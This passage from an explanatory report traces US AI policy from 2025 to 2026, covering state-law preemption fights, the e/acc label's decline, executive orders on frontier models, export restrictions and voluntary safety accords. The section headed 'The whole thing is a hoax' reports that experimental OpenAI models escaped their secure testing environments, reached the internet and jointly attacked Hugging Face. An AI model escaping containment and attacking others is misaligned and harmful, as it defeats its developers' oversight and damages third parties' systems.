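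Opponents objected most to the lack of federal rules to replace the state ones. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Supporters could answer that general laws would still apply and that Congress could set standards later, but Blackburn argued that Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted.

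The two sides disagreed less over states' rights than their rhetoric suggested. Supporters pointed out that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and Hayden himself calls preemption a normal part of American law, though he objected to its breadth in this case. The governors wanted states to remain "laboratories of democracy", which resembles e/acc's own argument that variety speeds up adaptation. That argument could favor fifty state experiments over one national rule, though e/acc's founders would have wanted most states to regulate very lightly.

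### The second attempt

In August 2025, technology investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) listed Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale among its backers. Filings the following January showed that it had raised $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million, together about half of the total.

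Sacks meanwhile attacked Anthropic, the AI company that had pushed hardest for regulation. On October 14, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, in this case allegedly by getting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments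 on AI, particularly on the need to maximize uses that help people.

Sacks was right that companies sometimes seek rules that shut out competitors, but state laws on frontier models apply to the developers of the largest models, Anthropic and a handful of rivals, and require little of startups that build on others' models. Anthropic also can't be the main cause of laws on deepfakes or musicians' voices, many of which Republican states passed for their own reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making his charge against Anthropic in August 2026.

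In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. UnHerd (2025) described the coalition against it as unusually broad, with Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri on the same side as progressive Democrats. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found that 57% of voters opposed the idea and 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with a third unsure. The question asked about "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence", which probably made people more likely to oppose it. Even so, supporters never had a similarly favourable poll to show nervous Republicans, and the attempt failed.

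### What the December order can and cannot do

On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Since an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, Trump used the powers he already had:

- **Lawsuits:** The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
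- **Funding:** The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states the broadband money that does not go towards building networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce such laws.
- **Federal standards:** The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.

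The funding condition was much like the one the Senate had voted down, except that Trump could apply it only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". In its lawsuits, the task force can argue that a state law is "preempted by existing Federal regulations", but there are few federal AI regulations to cite, partly because Trump spent the year removing them. It can also argue that a state is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. Either argument can block a state law only if a judge accepts it.

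The FTC theory is more inventive. Trump cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force a model to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. If so, a company that obeyed the law would be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids. The argument works only if the state requires false answers, and Colorado's law mostly required companies to assess and disclose risks.

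Trump conceded the main limit by asking Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress. He told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI. These exemptions addressed some of the objections critics had raised that summer, but they applied only to the proposed law, not to the task force.

### Where preemption stands in late 2026

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The FTC, which Trump had given 90 days, did not publish even a proposed statement until July. States continued to pursue their own legislation,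 and by June they were considering more than 1,500 AI bills, a record pace according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

By the end of November no court had ruled on the administration's theories. The administration came closest to a victory in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the discrimination law. In May, before any judge decided the case, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits may have helped, but Polis had already asked legislators in 2025 to rework the law, before Trump signed the order.

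Leading the Future had a similarly ambiguous success. Its first big target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman behind the state's RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to report safety incidents. When Bores ran for Congress, the group spent about $8 million against him, while Public First Action, a committee linked to Anthropic, spent about $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with most votes counted. But the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had backed Lasher, who had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the result would scare other candidates away from AI safety.

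The group wanted to scare candidates, as Fairshake had done. Attacks by that crypto fund had made politicians wary of opposing the crypto industry. Leicht's *Failing the Future* had argued in April that the plan was already failing because the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought him donations. He wrote that a climate of fear requires defeats that only the attacks can explain. He also criticised accelerationists for seeking "empty" preemption, which removes state rules without replacing them with federal ones, because it left them with no policies of their own when voters became worried about AI.

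Congress has since moved away from blocking state laws without setting federal rules in their place. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years and, in return, require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower and would stop states from adding new duties for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, and if they pass that version, California and New York could keep the laws that supporters of the moratorium most wanted to stop.

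## How the label faded and the policy changed course (2025 to 2026)

The name "e/acc" was probably already going out of use by the time Trump took office. Nadia Asparouhova, who had written about the movement's beginnings, said the label had "probably peaked last year" in Marketplace's *Trump’s election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), an interview published the day after the inauguration. Her remark was an informed impression rather than a count of searches or Twitter profiles, but later events fit it. When the Pentagon attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026, it offered "Americanism" as the alternative rather than the existing rival slogan, "effective accelerationism".

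Guillaume Verdon still uses the e/acc label. In July 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him at length for *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, and they spent more than twenty minutes on the physics behind e/acc. The movement's vocabulary has survived more widely than the full label. Journalists still use "accelerationist" for a political camp, and "decel" is still an insult. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, called Trump "an AI accelerationist from the start".

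### Why the name faded

The simplest explanation for the label's decline is that e/acc's supporters won and, with allies writing the policy, had less to protest. Asparouhova said the label had given way to a much more widespread confidence across the technology industry, whose members felt they finally had a say in government. But the label did not return when policy turned against e/acc's supporters for a while in 2026, as described below, and they again had something to protest.

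The label may also have faded because it no longer set anyone apart. In 2022 an engineer who said that AI would transform civilization stood out, but by 2025 most of the industry believed it. This explanation fits the timing about as well as the movement's victory does, and the two are hard to tell apart.

AI then became unpopular, and by June 2026 nearly twice as many voters viewed it negatively as positively, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). That gives politicians a good reason to avoid the label, but it does not explain well why the label peaked in 2024. Asparouhova describes e/acc as a response to an earlier backlash against technology companies, so its first supporters adopted the name partly because their work was unpopular.

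Asparouhova also thought e/acc was "not really a coherent ideology" but more like an umbrella term for several smaller subcultures. That helps explain how the name could disappear without a split or a public renunciation, since many people who used it had never accepted the ideas about thermodynamics. But e/acc was just as loose in 2023, when it was growing, so this doesn't explain why the name disappeared when it did.

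The explanation with the least evidence is that the association with Trump drove supporters away. Supporters had split about evenly between left and right in the early informal poll, so many had a reason to leave, and the label peaked in the year he won. But Asparouhova described the election as a celebratory moment for people in technology and mentioned no one who dropped the label because of it.

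Most likely, e/acc was more a mood than a doctrine, and people stopped using the name once the rest of the industry shared that mood. Trump and the polls probably do more to explain why nobody has revived it.

### Sacks's case against the doomers

In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks argued on X that events had refuted the doomers. He said they had predicted that the leading model would start improving itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the top models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He thought this was close to the best case, because several American companies were competing and none held all the power. He acknowledged that this could change.

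This is a testable version of e/acc's case for competition, and Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead. But that shows only that the companies are moving at similar speeds, and they could all be speeding up. His argument also addressed only one of the dangers. A model that helps people break into computer systems is still dangerous if five companies have one, arguably more so than if only one does.

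Sacks left his White House post on March 26, 2026, saying he had used up his time as a special government employee, according to Bose of Reuters. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, which has no power over agencies. He said he would keep working for Trump's AI framework, and within two months he had shown he could still influence policy from outside.

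### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Hospitals, banks and utilities could use such a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but attackers could also use it to shut those systems down.

Within weeks the White House was considering the kind of rules it had spent 2025 removing. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models might have to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reported that CAISI had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test models before release, and had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Rumman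 Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180" and worried that the administration wanted to use evaluations as a political tool.

Mythos probably changed minds because officials could worry about it without believing in an AI takeover. The AI Action Plan had already identified cyberattacks as a risk that CAISI should test for. The German Marshall Fund also points to political pressure from the coming midterm elections and from Steve Bannon's faction, which urged Trump to vet AI models. The populist right, which had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, was now asking for federal controls as well.

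Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that he reportedly did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says Sacks dropped his opposition once officials had cut the review period to 30 days.

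Trump signed the shorter version on June 2. The site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists it as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", on a page that still promises "our Nation will win" the AI race. The review works in stages:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design classified tests of what a model can do in cyberspace, and thresholds for calling it a "covered frontier model".
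2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. A clearinghouse brings developers together with operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure to fix the flaws that AI finds.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can apparently release its model even if the testers object. The testers are also short-staffed. CISA had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200, and CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees.

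Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) described a fundamental shift, while the German Marshall Fund called the order "far from an AI regulatory U-turn". The second description is more accurate, since Biden's order had made the largest developers report their safety tests, Trump's requires nothing of them, and the government was already testing unreleased models by agreement before June. The bigger change was in what officials were willing to consider. The difference between Hassett's drug comparison and the final text gives some idea of how much influence the accelerationists still had.

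The order also meets a standard that one of them, Ben Horowitz, had proposed. In a July 2024 podcast that Mike Masnick of Techdirt revisited, Horowitz compared AI rules to banning cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. But he added, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A model that finds serious vulnerabilities in widely used software could reasonably count as such a case.

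### The Fable 5 restriction and the "decel president"

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much harsher step, using its power over exports of sensitive technology rather than the order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model, which had come out that week. The Brennan Center says the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip that adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The classified tests did not exist yet, and Trump's order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing them.

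Some observers wondered whether officials were acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration's allies denied any connection. Whatever the motive, officials had restricted one company's product after a tip from another, with no published standard. This was close to what e/acc supporters had always said regulators would do. By October the Commerce Department was reviewing top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the voluntary process.

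Sriram Krishnan announced on June 6 that he would leave the White House at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). At the time, Trump was considering whether the government should buy stakes in AI companies, which he described as something like "a partnership with the American public". Government part-ownership would be nearly the opposite of the separation of AI and state that Verdon had asked for.

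PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had strongly backed Trump and was now reeling, with some people wishing for Biden-style regulation. That wish is understandable, since a company can plan for a reporting rule but not for a sudden order. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the accelerationists' own insult, "decel", to Trump and blamed them for the result because they had supported him.

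### "The whole thing is a hoax"

In September the president returned to accelerationist language, more aggressively than in 2025. OpenAI had reported that experimental models had broken out of their secure testing environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts code. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him.

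Trump answered on September 14 with six posts on Truth Social. In one, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster." He also compared the fear of AI to the investigations into his links with Russia. The same day he phoned in to a conference run by Sacks's podcast, during an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Two years earlier he had told Andreessen and Horowitz that AI was "very scary".

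Only part of this matched e/acc. Trump shared its contempt for doomers, but he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Verdon objected to central control because it depends on who is in charge. Trump's main argument for speed was still the race with China.

That week, the Pentagon posted its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called their ideology "pretty dystopian", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to the movement.

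Sacks had some facts on his side. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that one group linked to effective altruism reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement, though Amodei doesn't call himself an effective altruist. But funding can't explain why Musk, a Trump donor, gave the same warning, or why OpenAI's models got out. Sacks and Trump, the campaign's two leading voices, also contradicted each other. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit, while Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

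The campaign doesn't seem to have persuaded many people. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks began. Several polls followed within weeks:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
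- A Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters wanted new regulations.
- An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, as reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

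These polls show a weakness in the administration's case. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The polls can't show that the campaign backfired, because the escaped models and the executives' warnings were in the news at the same time.

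### Self-policing and the White House position in December 2026

The administration's actions that autumn were milder than Trump's posts. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Datoc's *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI on September 22. A week later, he and the leaders of AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic was among the six signatories, though Trump had mocked Amodei two weeks earlier for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".

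On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to bring the government's AI work together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as the other head, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The accelerationists are well represented, with Michael and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as vice chairs.

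According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules would be based on knowledge that soon goes out of date. He and other officials prefer outside audits and direct reports to company boards, because they think securities law then gives companies strong reasons to take safety seriously. This resembles Verdon's market approach to safety, except that the White House, not customers, asked for the audits.

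The task force has until February 2027, 120 days in all, to make its recommendations. It began by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The tech right kept its seats after the November elections, in which Democrats won the House, but its companies took on more commitments. In early December the task force agreed deadlines with the accord's signatories: SpaceX (which now includes Musk's AI business), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The pledges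 are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
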